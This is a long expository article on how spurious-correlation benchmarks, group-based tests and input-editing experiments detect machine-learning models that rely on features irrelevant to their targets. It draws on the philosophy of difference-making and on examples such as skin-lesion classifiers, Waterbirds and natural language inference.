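# Spurious correlation tests and structural probes for detecting distorted difference-making in machine learning models

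## What it means for a model to distort what makes a difference

In machine learning, developers get a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Doctors and scientists use the resulting models to make predictions, such as whether a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A model's target phenomenon is the part of the world that developers want it to predict or explain. No model matches its target in every respect. Economists reason about perfectly rational agents and physicists about planes without friction, and philosophers of science call such deliberate or accepted falsehoods idealizations. One influential way to tell harmless idealizations from those that ruin a model is to ask whether the falsehood concerns a difference-maker. A difference-maker is a factor on which the phenomenon depends, so leaving it out of an account changes what the account implies.

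A skin-lesion classifier, which labels photographs of moles as benign or malignant, can contain both sorts of falsehood. Philosopher Emily Sullivan's 2023 paper *Do ML models represent their targets?* discusses a well-known classifier that Andre Esteva and colleagues built on a network called Inception-v3. The network requires images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the developers had to resize their photographs, and its input therefore differs from what a dermatologist saw. This difference is harmless if the resized images preserve the colours and outlines that distinguish a melanoma from an ordinary mole. But suppose that many of the training photographs come from clinics where doctors mark suspicious moles with surgical ink. A classifier could score well on such photographs by responding to the ink, even though the ink makes no difference to whether a mole is cancerous.

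### How a model comes to depend on a feature

Training starts from a set of inputs, such as photographs, each with a label. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and an automatic procedure changes these numbers until the formula's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer has in mind some function f that would give the right label for any input, and training produces an approximation of it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the procedure finds. Researchers use the term inductive bias for the kind of function a learning system tends to find when several fit the data.

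A feature is a property of the input that a model can use. Developers once wrote code to extract the features they thought relevant. Modern networks derive their own from raw pixels or text, which is convenient but can lead them to use irrelevant ones. In a stock example that Bell and Wang retell, a classifier has to distinguish cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels in the desert, so a classifier that uses the background does well until it is given a cow on sand. The animal's shape is a core feature, one related to the target in the way the model is meant to learn. The background is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but lacks that relationship to the target. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its output.

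A neural network computes a series of intermediate lists of numbers between its input and its output. Each list is a representation of the input. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers beforehand, so researchers have to test whether a given list carries information about, say, the border of a mole, and then test separately whether the rest of the network uses that information.

A model's architecture is the part of its design that developers fix before training: how many layers it has, which numbers feed into which, and what form the input must take. The architecture limits which functions training can find and makes some easier to find than others. It can therefore build a false assumption about the target into the model before training begins.

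### Strevens's criterion

The idea of a difference-maker used here comes largely from the philosopher Michael Strevens. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) holds that a good explanation tells a causal story containing only the factors that decide whether the phenomenon occurs, and leaves out those that merely affect how it occurs. To find these factors, he starts with what the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Depth* describes as a veridical causal model, a set of true statements P₁, …, Pₙ that together entail that the event E happens, by a derivation that follows the direction of causal influence. He then removes one statement and checks whether the rest still entail E. If they do, the statement was not needed. If they don't, he tries replacing it with a vaguer one. The difference-makers are what remains when nothing more can be removed.

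The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates the procedure with a shattering window. A full physical account of the impact would determine the path of every crack. If the question is only whether the window shatters, nearly all of that detail can be removed and the conclusion still follows. Explaining why one crack ran to the left requires much more of it. Something is therefore a difference-maker only relative to a particular phenomenon, so anyone who applies the criterion to a classifier must first specify the phenomenon, such as that a mole is malignant or that it will spread within a year.

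Removing a factor from an account also differs from denying it, because removal means saying nothing about the factor. In *Mackie Remixed*, which revives an idea of the philosopher John Mackie, Strevens (2007) imagines a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. If the account says nothing about gravity, gravity could be strong enough to pull the ball to the ground before it reaches the jar. The account then no longer entails that the jar breaks, so gravity made a difference. The everyday test, which considers what would have happened without the factor, can give a different answer. If the sultan's mother was standing by with her own cannonball, ready to throw it if the prince failed, the jar would have broken even without his throw, so by the everyday test his throw made no difference. By Strevens's procedure it did, because some set of true statements, none of them about the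 mother, entails the breaking only if it includes his throw.

These subtleties also arise in practice when testing neural networks. A network needs a number for every pixel, so a tester who removes part of an image has to fill the gap with something, such as black, blur or a patch of plain skin, and the result may depend on her choice. Redundant features also cause trouble. If ink and a ruler in the picture are each enough to make the network output "malignant", erasing only one of them leaves the output unchanged, so a test that changes one feature at a time will fail to detect either.

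Strevens infers from the criterion that a good idealization distorts only factors that make no difference. His main example is Boyle's law, which states that the pressure and volume of a gas are inversely proportional at constant temperature. The usual explanation treats the molecules as infinitely small, so that they never collide, and ignores the long-range forces between them, although real molecules do collide and attract one another. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens describes the simplest kind of idealization as taking a true model and setting one of its parameters to a false value, often zero.

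Physicists can check that the move is safe here. The ideal gas law, which extends Boyle's by adding temperature and the amount of gas, is PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T temperature. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points to the more accurate virial equation, which restores the interactions term by term:

PV = nRT (1 + B·n/V + C·(n/V)² + …)

Here B and C depend on temperature and represent interactions among pairs and triples of molecules, respectively. In a thin gas, n/V is small, so the added terms approach zero and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. At high pressure, the terms are too large to ignore, and physicists need another law, such as van der Waals's. Whether the ideal law's falsehood is harmless therefore depends on the conditions in which the law is used.

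Strevens sees a further use for such falsehoods: by leaving collisions out in the face of the facts, the physicist signals that they are irrelevant to Boyle's law. The developers of a skin classifier are seldom in a position to signal anything of the kind. They shrink the photographs because the network demands it, and they have no complete theory of melanoma into which they could put the lost detail back to see whether the diagnosis changes. For them experiment has to do the work that derivation does for the gas. (The rule has its critics too. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* calls this defence of idealization the standard view, and some philosophers deny that anyone can separate a model's true parts from its false ones so neatly.)

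### Sullivan's proposal

In a 2023 paper, Sullivan rejects the argument that machine learning models fail to give understanding because they do not resemble, and so do not represent, their targets. A model that multiplies arrays of pixel values looks nothing like a disease, but scientists also use toy models to good effect, and these are very simple and very false. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, people on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board ends up segregated. Unlike any real city, the model has no moving costs or institutional racism, yet it shows how a mild preference can be enough to make a city prone to segregation.

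Sullivan extends the defence to the shrunken photographs. On an account of representation she takes from James Nguyen, a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama supports the same conclusions about him as an ordinary one, provided the viewer knows how to undo the inversion. She thinks a resized picture of a mole works the same way. The comparison is a little generous, because shrinking an image permanently discards detail and inverting its colours does not. Her argument works only if the lost detail had no bearing on the diagnosis, which is the same question Strevens raises.

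Instead of resemblance, Sullivan proposes what she calls the idealization failure hypothesis: complex or opaque models fail to give understanding of real phenomena when their idealizations fail. She writes that idealizations can enter through the architecture, the preparation of the data, training, what the finished model relies on, and its use on unfamiliar cases. Her example for architecture is the fully connected network, in which every number in one layer feeds every number in the next. She argues that using such a network means assuming that its inputs are causally independent, whereas indicators of a disease often influence one another. This is open to dispute, since the later layers can combine the inputs freely. A structural idealization is a false assumption about the target that comes from a model's architecture or input format, not from its training examples. Whether a given design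 contains one depends on the target, because an assumption such as causal independence is true of some targets and false of others.

In a single sentence of the paper, Sullivan suggests that spurious correlation tests, or new tests that probe architectures for structural idealizations, may help to uncover distortions of difference-making. She describes no protocol. She also says she has no account of idealization failure in machine learning and leaves it for later work. On her view, most models suffer from link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting them to the phenomenon they are about, so a model could pass these tests and still lack that evidence. In her 2024 paper, she says that an idealization fails when it falls short of its purpose or of the standards that go with that purpose, but she applies this to methods for explaining a model's decisions, not to the models themselves.

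### The output and the phenomenon

The later paper supplies a distinction that the proposal needs. The model-world question is how a machine learning model idealizes the phenomenon. The model-model question is how an explanation method, itself a simplified model, idealizes the machine learning model it describes. More broadly, what makes a difference to the classifier's output is a separate question from what makes a difference to the disease.

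Sullivan adapts Strevens's procedure to the model-model question. Let b be the classifier, X all the features of an input, and I the features that an explanation method marks as irrelevant. Removing any subset Y of I should not change the decision, so that b(X − Y) = b(X). She knew of no experimental test that captured this rule, though experiments that delete parts of the input come close. If a method passes and correctly reports that the ink drives the decision and the mole's border does not, that finding becomes a criticism of the classifier only with a further premise from medicine, that borders bear on melanoma and ink does not. Any test for distorted difference-making therefore has to combine a finding about the model with a claim about the world, and an error in either undermines the result. Errors about the model are fairly common. Sullivan cites a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues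 in which the best explanation method reached only about 85% agreement with the model it described.

Diagnosis complicates the claim about the world because it reasons from effect to cause, whereas Strevens's derivations run from cause to effect. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the textbook example of a flagpole, whose height and the position of the sun explain the length of its shadow, though the shadow ordinarily does not explain the height. The visible features of a mole are mostly effects too, such as the uneven colour that a melanoma causes. If only causes could be difference-makers, nearly everything in the photograph would be excluded, and a dermatologist would be as guilty of distortion as the classifier. For diagnosis, the term therefore also has to cover features that would probably have been different had the disease been absent. Sullivan allows for this, noting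 that difference-making may be probabilistic or logical as well as causal.

The wider sense may also cover ink, because ink can depend on the disease too. The melanoma changes how the mole looks, which worries the doctor, who then marks it with a pen. Unlike colour, ink is tied to the disease through the judgement that the classifier ought to supply, and that tie breaks as soon as a clinic marks every mole or none. A tester therefore needs some view of what the classifier is for to call colour a core feature and ink a spurious one.

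A model can distort difference-making in three ways. It can include a false factor, such as the ink. It can omit a real one, as when a classifier that receives a single photograph cannot tell whether the mole has grown since last year, which dermatologists want to know. Or it can give a real factor the wrong role, such as treating an irregular border as a sign of health or using borders only when the skin is pale. Some of these distortions are easier to find than others. A tester can check for reliance on ink by erasing it and seeing whether the output changes. To find an omission, she has to learn what is missing from a source other than the model. A classifier that misuses borders will pass any test that checks only whether its output responds to them.

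### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal and arises by chance or because a third factor produces both sides of it. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase governs both, so altering the tide would not change the light. This definition fits classification badly because it counts that correlation as spurious even though it is stable and a model could use moonlight to predict tides reasonably well. The definition may also fail to count the correlation between surgical ink and disease as spurious, since the disease is part of the reason the ink is there.

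Machine learning researchers mostly do not use the conventional statistical definition of "spurious". Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, drew 200 at random from the 713 they found, kept the 49 that were relevant and added 16 influential ones. Across these 65 works they found four senses of "spurious", which often went unstated. They illustrate these senses with a study by John Zech and colleagues, who trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the output highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position varied between hospitals, and the network used it as a clue to how common pneumonia was at each one.

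If "spurious" means irrelevant to the task, the token is spurious because it has nothing to do with finding pneumonia. This sense is close to what Sullivan's proposal requires, but it is only as clear as the statement of the task. Bell and Wang show a photograph of an angler posing with his catch, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The label is "tench", so only the fish is relevant, though anyone describing the picture would also mention the man.

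Under the generalizability criterion, the token is spurious because its correlation will not hold at another hospital. Researchers who use this criterion have to say which other hospitals they mean, since no correlation holds under every change of circumstances. If the model is used only at the three hospitals and they all keep their habits, the token is not spurious by this criterion.

A third group of papers uses human-likeness as the test. No physician, for example, would diagnose pneumonia from a token. Bell and Wang object that people in different societies see differently, and that developers often want systems that outperform people or avoid their biases. A network that found a real sign of disease that no radiologist had noticed would fail this test even though it was right about the disease.

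In the fourth sense, harmfulness, the token is spurious because it may lead to a wrong diagnosis and injure a patient. Correlations that are real and stable can also cause harm. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with toxic comments, and a filter that uses this correlation will remove harmless posts that contain the word "gay".

The sense of "spurious" a tester chooses therefore determines what counts as failure. X-rays from a fourth hospital test generalizability, and a comparison with radiologists tests human-likeness. A model can fail either test while responding to the right features, for example if the new images are blurred or the radiologists are wrong. It can also pass both while responding to the wrong features, if the fourth hospital places its tokens as one of the first three does or if the radiologists make the same mistake as the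 model. Relevance is the sense that matters for distorted difference-making, and results on generalizability or human-likeness are evidence about relevance only if an argument connects them.

The other half of Sullivan's proposal, probing architectures, is easily confused with the "structural probe" of language model research. That term usually means John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's syntactic structural probe, a small trained model that recovers a sentence's parse tree from the distances between word representations. It detects what a network encodes about grammar after training. Sullivan means a test of the assumptions about the target that are built into a model's design, for which "architecture test" is the safer name. A network could encode grammar perfectly and still have false assumptions about the phenomenon built into its design.

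## Test sets in which the spurious correlation is broken

The commonest test for reliance on a spurious feature needs no access to the inside of a model. A tester names a feature she suspects, such as the background of a photograph, and sorts labelled examples into groups by class and feature together. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. The training data mostly pair each class with one value of the feature. The test data contain plenty of examples that break the pairing, and the tester measures the model's accuracy in each group separately. The lowest of these figures is the worst-group accuracy. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, define it as a minimum over every combination of class y and spurious feature a:

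worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of P(the model's answer is y, for an example from group (y, a))

### Why average accuracy can favour the wrong rule

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of birds, and we classify them with two rules. One rule uses only the background, and the other uses only the bird and misclassifies one photograph in ten.

| Group | Images | Background rule | Bird rule |
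|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Average over all images | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 90% |

The background rule's average accuracy is five points higher than the bird rule's, so ordinary training, which minimizes average error, favors it. Testing on new photographs in the same proportions would lead to the same mistake. With 250 test images in each group, however, the background rule's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the bird rule's would stay at 90%.

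A correlation in the training data does not guarantee that a network will use it. Deng and colleagues analysed a small two-layer network whose inputs contain a core feature of strength β_c, a spurious feature of strength β_s and noise. If α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature points to the right label, the network learns the spurious feature first when

β_c³ < β_s³(2α − 1)

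At α = 0.95 the bracket equals 0.9, so a background only slightly stronger than the bird is enough to meet the condition. At α = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero and the condition cannot hold. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it quickly even from lopsided data. Real networks are far more complicated, but the result explains why a tester has to examine the trained model as well as count how often background and label coincide.

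### Waterbirds and other early benchmarks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, an image set still in use in 2026, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs, using outlines supplied with the images, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

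In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the other groups as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds and includes 642 waterbirds on land.

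Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. It scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data, and 60.0% in its worst group. A rule that used only the background would have scored 95% and 0%, so the network was using the birds to some extent. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the scores were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to those of the background rule. The network apparently learned to use the background first and the birds later.

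They also adapted two existing datasets. CelebA, from 2015, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the suspected feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of its 162,770 training images. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 41.1%. In MultiNLI, from 2018, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its writers often used words such as "never" in contradictions, so the suspected feature is negation. The language model BERT had an average accuracy of 82.5%, and 65.7% in its worst group.

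In CivilComments, a dataset from 2019, models classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. The dataset therefore tests for the fault described earlier, in which a filter removes harmless posts that contain the word "gay".

HANS, which Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, tests models already trained on a dataset such as MultiNLI. It checks whether a model predicts that one sentence implies another because they share words. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", though it contains every word of the second sentence. The models tested, including BERT, mostly failed on such pairs.

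### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers have mostly used such benchmarks to find which training method best prevents reliance on spurious features. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the answer depends heavily on the benchmark. The paper drew on published scores for SubpopBench, a library that compares 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds was DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer. On NICO++, a set of photographs of common objects, animals and plants in varied settings, DFR was second worst. Both benchmarks were hard enough to separate the methods, whose worst-group accuracies averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with a standard deviation of about six points on each.

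The paper proposes three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: a model that developers train in the ordinary way, by empirical risk minimization (ERM), must do clearly worse in some groups than in others.
- Discriminative power: different training methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

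Convergent validity calls for a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. A count of how often feature and label coincide won't do, because it would stay the same if the backgrounds were pure noise and no network could use them. Bell and colleagues instead train the same network twice. One copy, M_ERM, learns in the ordinary way. For the other, M_RW, each example gets a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for as much in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land. They then compare the two copies on the worst test group (WG):

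K = log [ P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_RW) / P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_ERM) ]

Here X_WG stands for the inputs in that group and Y_WG for their correct labels, so each probability measures how well a copy predicts those labels. K is high when reweighting helps a lot, which suggests that the spurious correlation was causing the poor performance. A K near or below zero suggests some other cause.

The statistic K responded sensibly to changes in Waterbirds. Strengthening the correlation or adding noise to the birds raised K, while adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it. Scrambling the group labels made K less informative.

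They also made two benchmarks as checks. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants correlates those two classes with whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier did no better than chance at telling the continents apart, so the correlation is of no practical use to a network. The table gives the paper's main measurements. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and higher convergent validity is better.

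| Benchmark | Suspected feature | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| Citybirds | background | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| CelebA | gender | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | race and gender | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| CivilComments | identity mentioned | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
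| Coloured MNIST (digits) | colour | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | indoors or outdoors | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| ImageNetBG | background | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Animals vs. Plants | continent | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| MultiNLI | negation | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

ImageNetBG, nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, fails all three requirements. The version in SubpopBench has no background labels, so the methods could use only class labels. Animals vs. Plants fails on convergent validity, as expected of a benchmark without a usable spurious correlation. MultiNLI also fails on convergent validity, but this result is less certain because K depends on the network. The paper warns against comparing values from ResNet-50 with values from BERT, and only one other benchmark in the table uses text.

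The reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++ also depends on whose scores one uses. In the paper's own runs, LISA, a method that blends pairs of training examples, scored highest on Waterbirds, with 86.98%. CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and GroupDRO, which all compensate in some way for rare groups or classes, did well fairly consistently across benchmarks.

Bell and colleagues suggest computing K for a new dataset and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the nearest K. This gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets, though the gains were mostly small. On MetaShift, the method chosen this way reached only 72.31%, while the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks reached 80.00%.

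### Testing one finished model

All of this concerns the choice of a training method. Someone testing a finished mole classifier cannot use Waterbirds to find out whether it relies on surgical ink. Waterbirds comes with its own training set, and it tests for reliance on a correlation that its designers built into that set. The tester needs a test set designed for the suspected correlation, with inked and clean images of both benign and malignant moles.

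The three requirements then apply differently. A gap between groups, which a dataset had to show to qualify as a benchmark, is now her finding. She needs reason to think that a model that ignored the ink would have scored better, rather than a test that can distinguish between 22 methods. To get that evidence, K suggests training a second copy with reweighted groups and seeing whether the gap closes. This requires the original training data and the means to retrain, which outsiders testing a commercial product seldom have.

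NICO++ shows why the extra step matters. The labelled settings are probably not the main cause of errors there, since K was −0.47, meaning that the reweighted copy did worse than the ordinary one in the worst group. Even the best method reached only 37.78% in that group, and that score alone would suggest heavy reliance on the setting. The labelled settings may not be the main cause in Dollar Street either, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Its K is also low, although vision models do markedly worse on its pictures from outside the West.

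### Failures inside a good average

Many evaluations skip the labelled groups and test models on data from a new source, such as another hospital. The models that do best on familiar data usually do best there too, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. Some have taken this as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice, since a model that exploited one should do better on familiar data and worse on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) had already reported exceptions, with inverse patterns, to differing extents, on four of the five datasets it added to an initial study of tissue slides.

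Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that when models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data, the pattern is often a result of averaging over the new examples. In their method, OODSelect, they train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and record which new examples each model gets right. They then search for a subset of the new examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with accuracy on the familiar data. To guard against flukes, they measure the final correlation on models that were not used in the search.

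They trained 1,800 models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth hospital system. Over all these test images, the models' accuracy at the new hospital system had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the original four collections. On a selected subset of 55,000 test images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60.

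Both figures can be true at once. In a hypothetical example, a weak model gets 70% of the subset and 50% of the remaining images right, while a strong model gets 65% and 90%. Overall accuracy then rises from about 65% with the weak model to 71% with the strong one, even though the strong model does worse on the subset, which contains more than three quarters of the patients.

Difficulty alone does not explain the inverted correlation in the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation close to zero in the images that models misclassified most often, while random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The inversion was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and those used for the final measurement came from different architecture families.

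The largest subset with a clear inversion varied widely in size between datasets. In PACS, which contains drawings and photographs of objects, it held only 6% of the images. In CivilComments, tested with 710 language models ranging from BERT to GPT-2, it held about half of 52,823 comments.

In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst model for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. This claim is stronger than the correlations support, because a correlation of −0.60 describes a downward trend with many exceptions, and the model that performs best on the original data need not perform worst on the new data.

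The method also does not identify the cause of the failures. Compared with the full set, the selected X-rays included more patients with a miscellaneous category of lung-lining conditions (68% against 61%), and smaller selections differed in the patients' sex and race. These differences only suggest possible causes. Differences in labelling could have a similar effect. If the new hospital calls borderline scans normal and the others call them abnormal, the models that best learned the others' convention will be wrong most often. The study is therefore strong evidence that averages hide failures, but weaker evidence that spurious features cause them.

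### Vision-language models

The group design assumes that someone knows what the training data contained. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from web-scale collections that nobody has labelled for suspect features. Salaudeen and colleagues tested some of these models on their selected subsets and found positive correlations almost everywhere. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the "familiar" and "new" images may both be unfamiliar to such models, or both may have been in the training data.

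In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations in a model's errors. They put 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images to GPT-4o, which got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of those errors to spurious features, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because the image contains an umbrella, even though the day is visibly sunny.

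For each case, they then generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse on the images with the feature. This left 124 cases, each with one original image and the ten generated images with the feature.

All fifteen models tested scored below the guessing rate of 40.7% on the original images. The best two, both open models, scored 37.9%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0%. The scores are low partly because the original images include only ones that GPT-4o had already got wrong, and models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. On the generated images with the misleading feature, o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

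Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the misleading feature, but they compare artificial pictures with mostly natural ones. The matched pictures without the feature would have been a cleaner control, but the main results table omits them. Not all 124 cases are spurious correlations in the usual sense. The benchmark includes a mannequin mistaken for a person because the two look alike, and its largest category, at 37.1%, covers errors in which the most eye-catching object distracts the model.

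Two further results suggest that the models can often detect the evidence they fail to use. Prompting GPT-4o to list possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them raised its score on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on generated pictures raised its accuracy on unseen kinds of spurious correlation from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its overall performance fell by about 14%, so some of what it unlearned had been useful.

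The newest systems in that comparison, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old by late 2026. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers more recent but small open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and adapts the four groups to yes-or-no questions. The method sorts photographs by whether they contain a given object and whether they contain a cue that usually accompanies it, then asks the model whether the object is present. A "yes" to a photograph with the cue but without the object suggests that the model relied on the cue.

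Training the models to unlearn such answers reportedly reduced these errors, without lowering overall performance in most settings. This suggests that background cues had been driving some of the answers. But a model that had only become more likely to say "no" would also make fewer of these errors, so its accuracy on objects without their usual cue is just as important.

### Unnamed features and other causes of a gap

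A tester can form groups only for a feature that someone has thought of and labelled. If a skin classifier ignores ink but responds to rulers, a test set that varies only the ink will not reveal its reliance on rulers. Using a language model to generate candidate cues, as in the unlearning study, widens the search to any feature that can be described in words. OODSelect needs no named feature, but it returns a set of images that someone must interpret. Both methods may miss some features. For example, Salaudeen and colleagues cite work in which networks predicted patients' race from chest X-rays using signs that people have so far been unable to see.

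Labels for a closely related feature can sometimes substitute for labels of the spurious feature itself. Sagawa and colleagues repeated a CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Training to improve performance on the worst of these groups still gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the exact labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

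Dividing a test set into more groups also leaves fewer examples in each. Even with four groups, CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 41% on them has a margin of error of about seven points.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so naming the feature does not settle the question. The backgrounds in Waterbirds count as spurious under the generalizability criterion that Bell and Wang describe, but only because the designers broke the correlation in the test set. In the wild, a bird's species influences where it lives, and birdwatchers rightly use habitat as a clue. In the broad sense of difference-making that diagnosis requires, water behind a wild duck is evidence that it is a duck. A low score on Waterbirds is a fault only if the task is to recognise the bird from its own appearance.

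Good worst-group accuracy can also hide failures within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes tests that changed the make-up of the smallest groups, such as the mix of species in Waterbirds. The training method Deng and colleagues had proposed scored slightly higher than its rivals on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change.

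A bad score can also mislead, because a model may do poorly on a group simply because it has few training examples. In the Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues found that the ordinary network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but was only 60.0% accurate on new images from its worst group. It may have relied on the background and memorised the exceptions, or 56 examples may have been too few to learn from.

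Animals vs. Plants helps to separate these explanations because its groups are exactly the same sizes as those in Waterbirds, but its spurious feature is useless to the network. Accuracy still varied by 6.47 points between its groups, about half the spread in Waterbirds. The tasks differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would not isolate the effect of the spurious feature, but a fair part of a typical accuracy gap between groups may have nothing to do with spurious features.

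Comparing groups within a class removes some of this ambiguity. If waterbirds are hard to recognise or rare overall, the network should have low accuracy on both groups of waterbirds. If the background is misleading the network, accuracy should be lower for waterbirds on land than on water, and lower for landbirds on water than on land. The Waterbirds dataset suits this comparison because its images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so any bird could be put on any background. CelebA's photographs don't allow this control. Blond men may differ from blond women in hair length as well as gender, and short hair may be harder to classify regardless of what the network has learned about men.

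## Experiments that remove or edit parts of the input

A tester who edits the inputs controls what changes, so she can rule out some of the other causes of a gap between groups. She can remove the part of the input that should determine the answer and check whether the model is still accurate. Or she can change one suspect feature, keep everything else the same, and compare the model's outputs before and after.

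### Removing the part that should matter

Natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI and HANS, suits the first design well. Each example has a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it contradicts it, and neutral if it does neither. Because the label depends on how the two sentences relate, a model that sees only hypotheses should do no better than chance.

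Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small language model, ELECTRA-Small, on SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. The model reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences. A second copy, trained on the hypotheses alone, reached 61.6%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three equally common labels.

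The hypotheses give the answer away because of how people wrote them. Crowdworkers saw a premise taken from an image caption and had to invent a hypothesis for each label. An easy way to contradict a sentence about a boy in a pool is to write "Nobody is in a pool", and an easy way to write something implied is to be vaguer, so that a dog in a field becomes an animal outside. To find the telltale phrases, Román Jaimes scored each pair of adjacent words w against each label l:

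score(w, l) = log(count of w with l) × log( P(l | w) / P(l) )

"Nobody is" had the highest score for contradiction. It occurs 1,784 times, always with the label contradiction, so its score is about 7.5 × 1.1, or a little over 8. The logarithm of the count keeps very common but uninformative phrases such as "in the" from dominating the list.

Román Jaimes infers that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from shortcuts of this kind, but this doesn't follow for the model that sees both sentences. The 61.6% is the accuracy of a different model, trained only on hypotheses. It shows that the data permit a shortcut, but not whether the model that sees both sentences uses it. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts the premise about the boy, so a model would give the same answer whether it compared the sentences or looked for "nobody".

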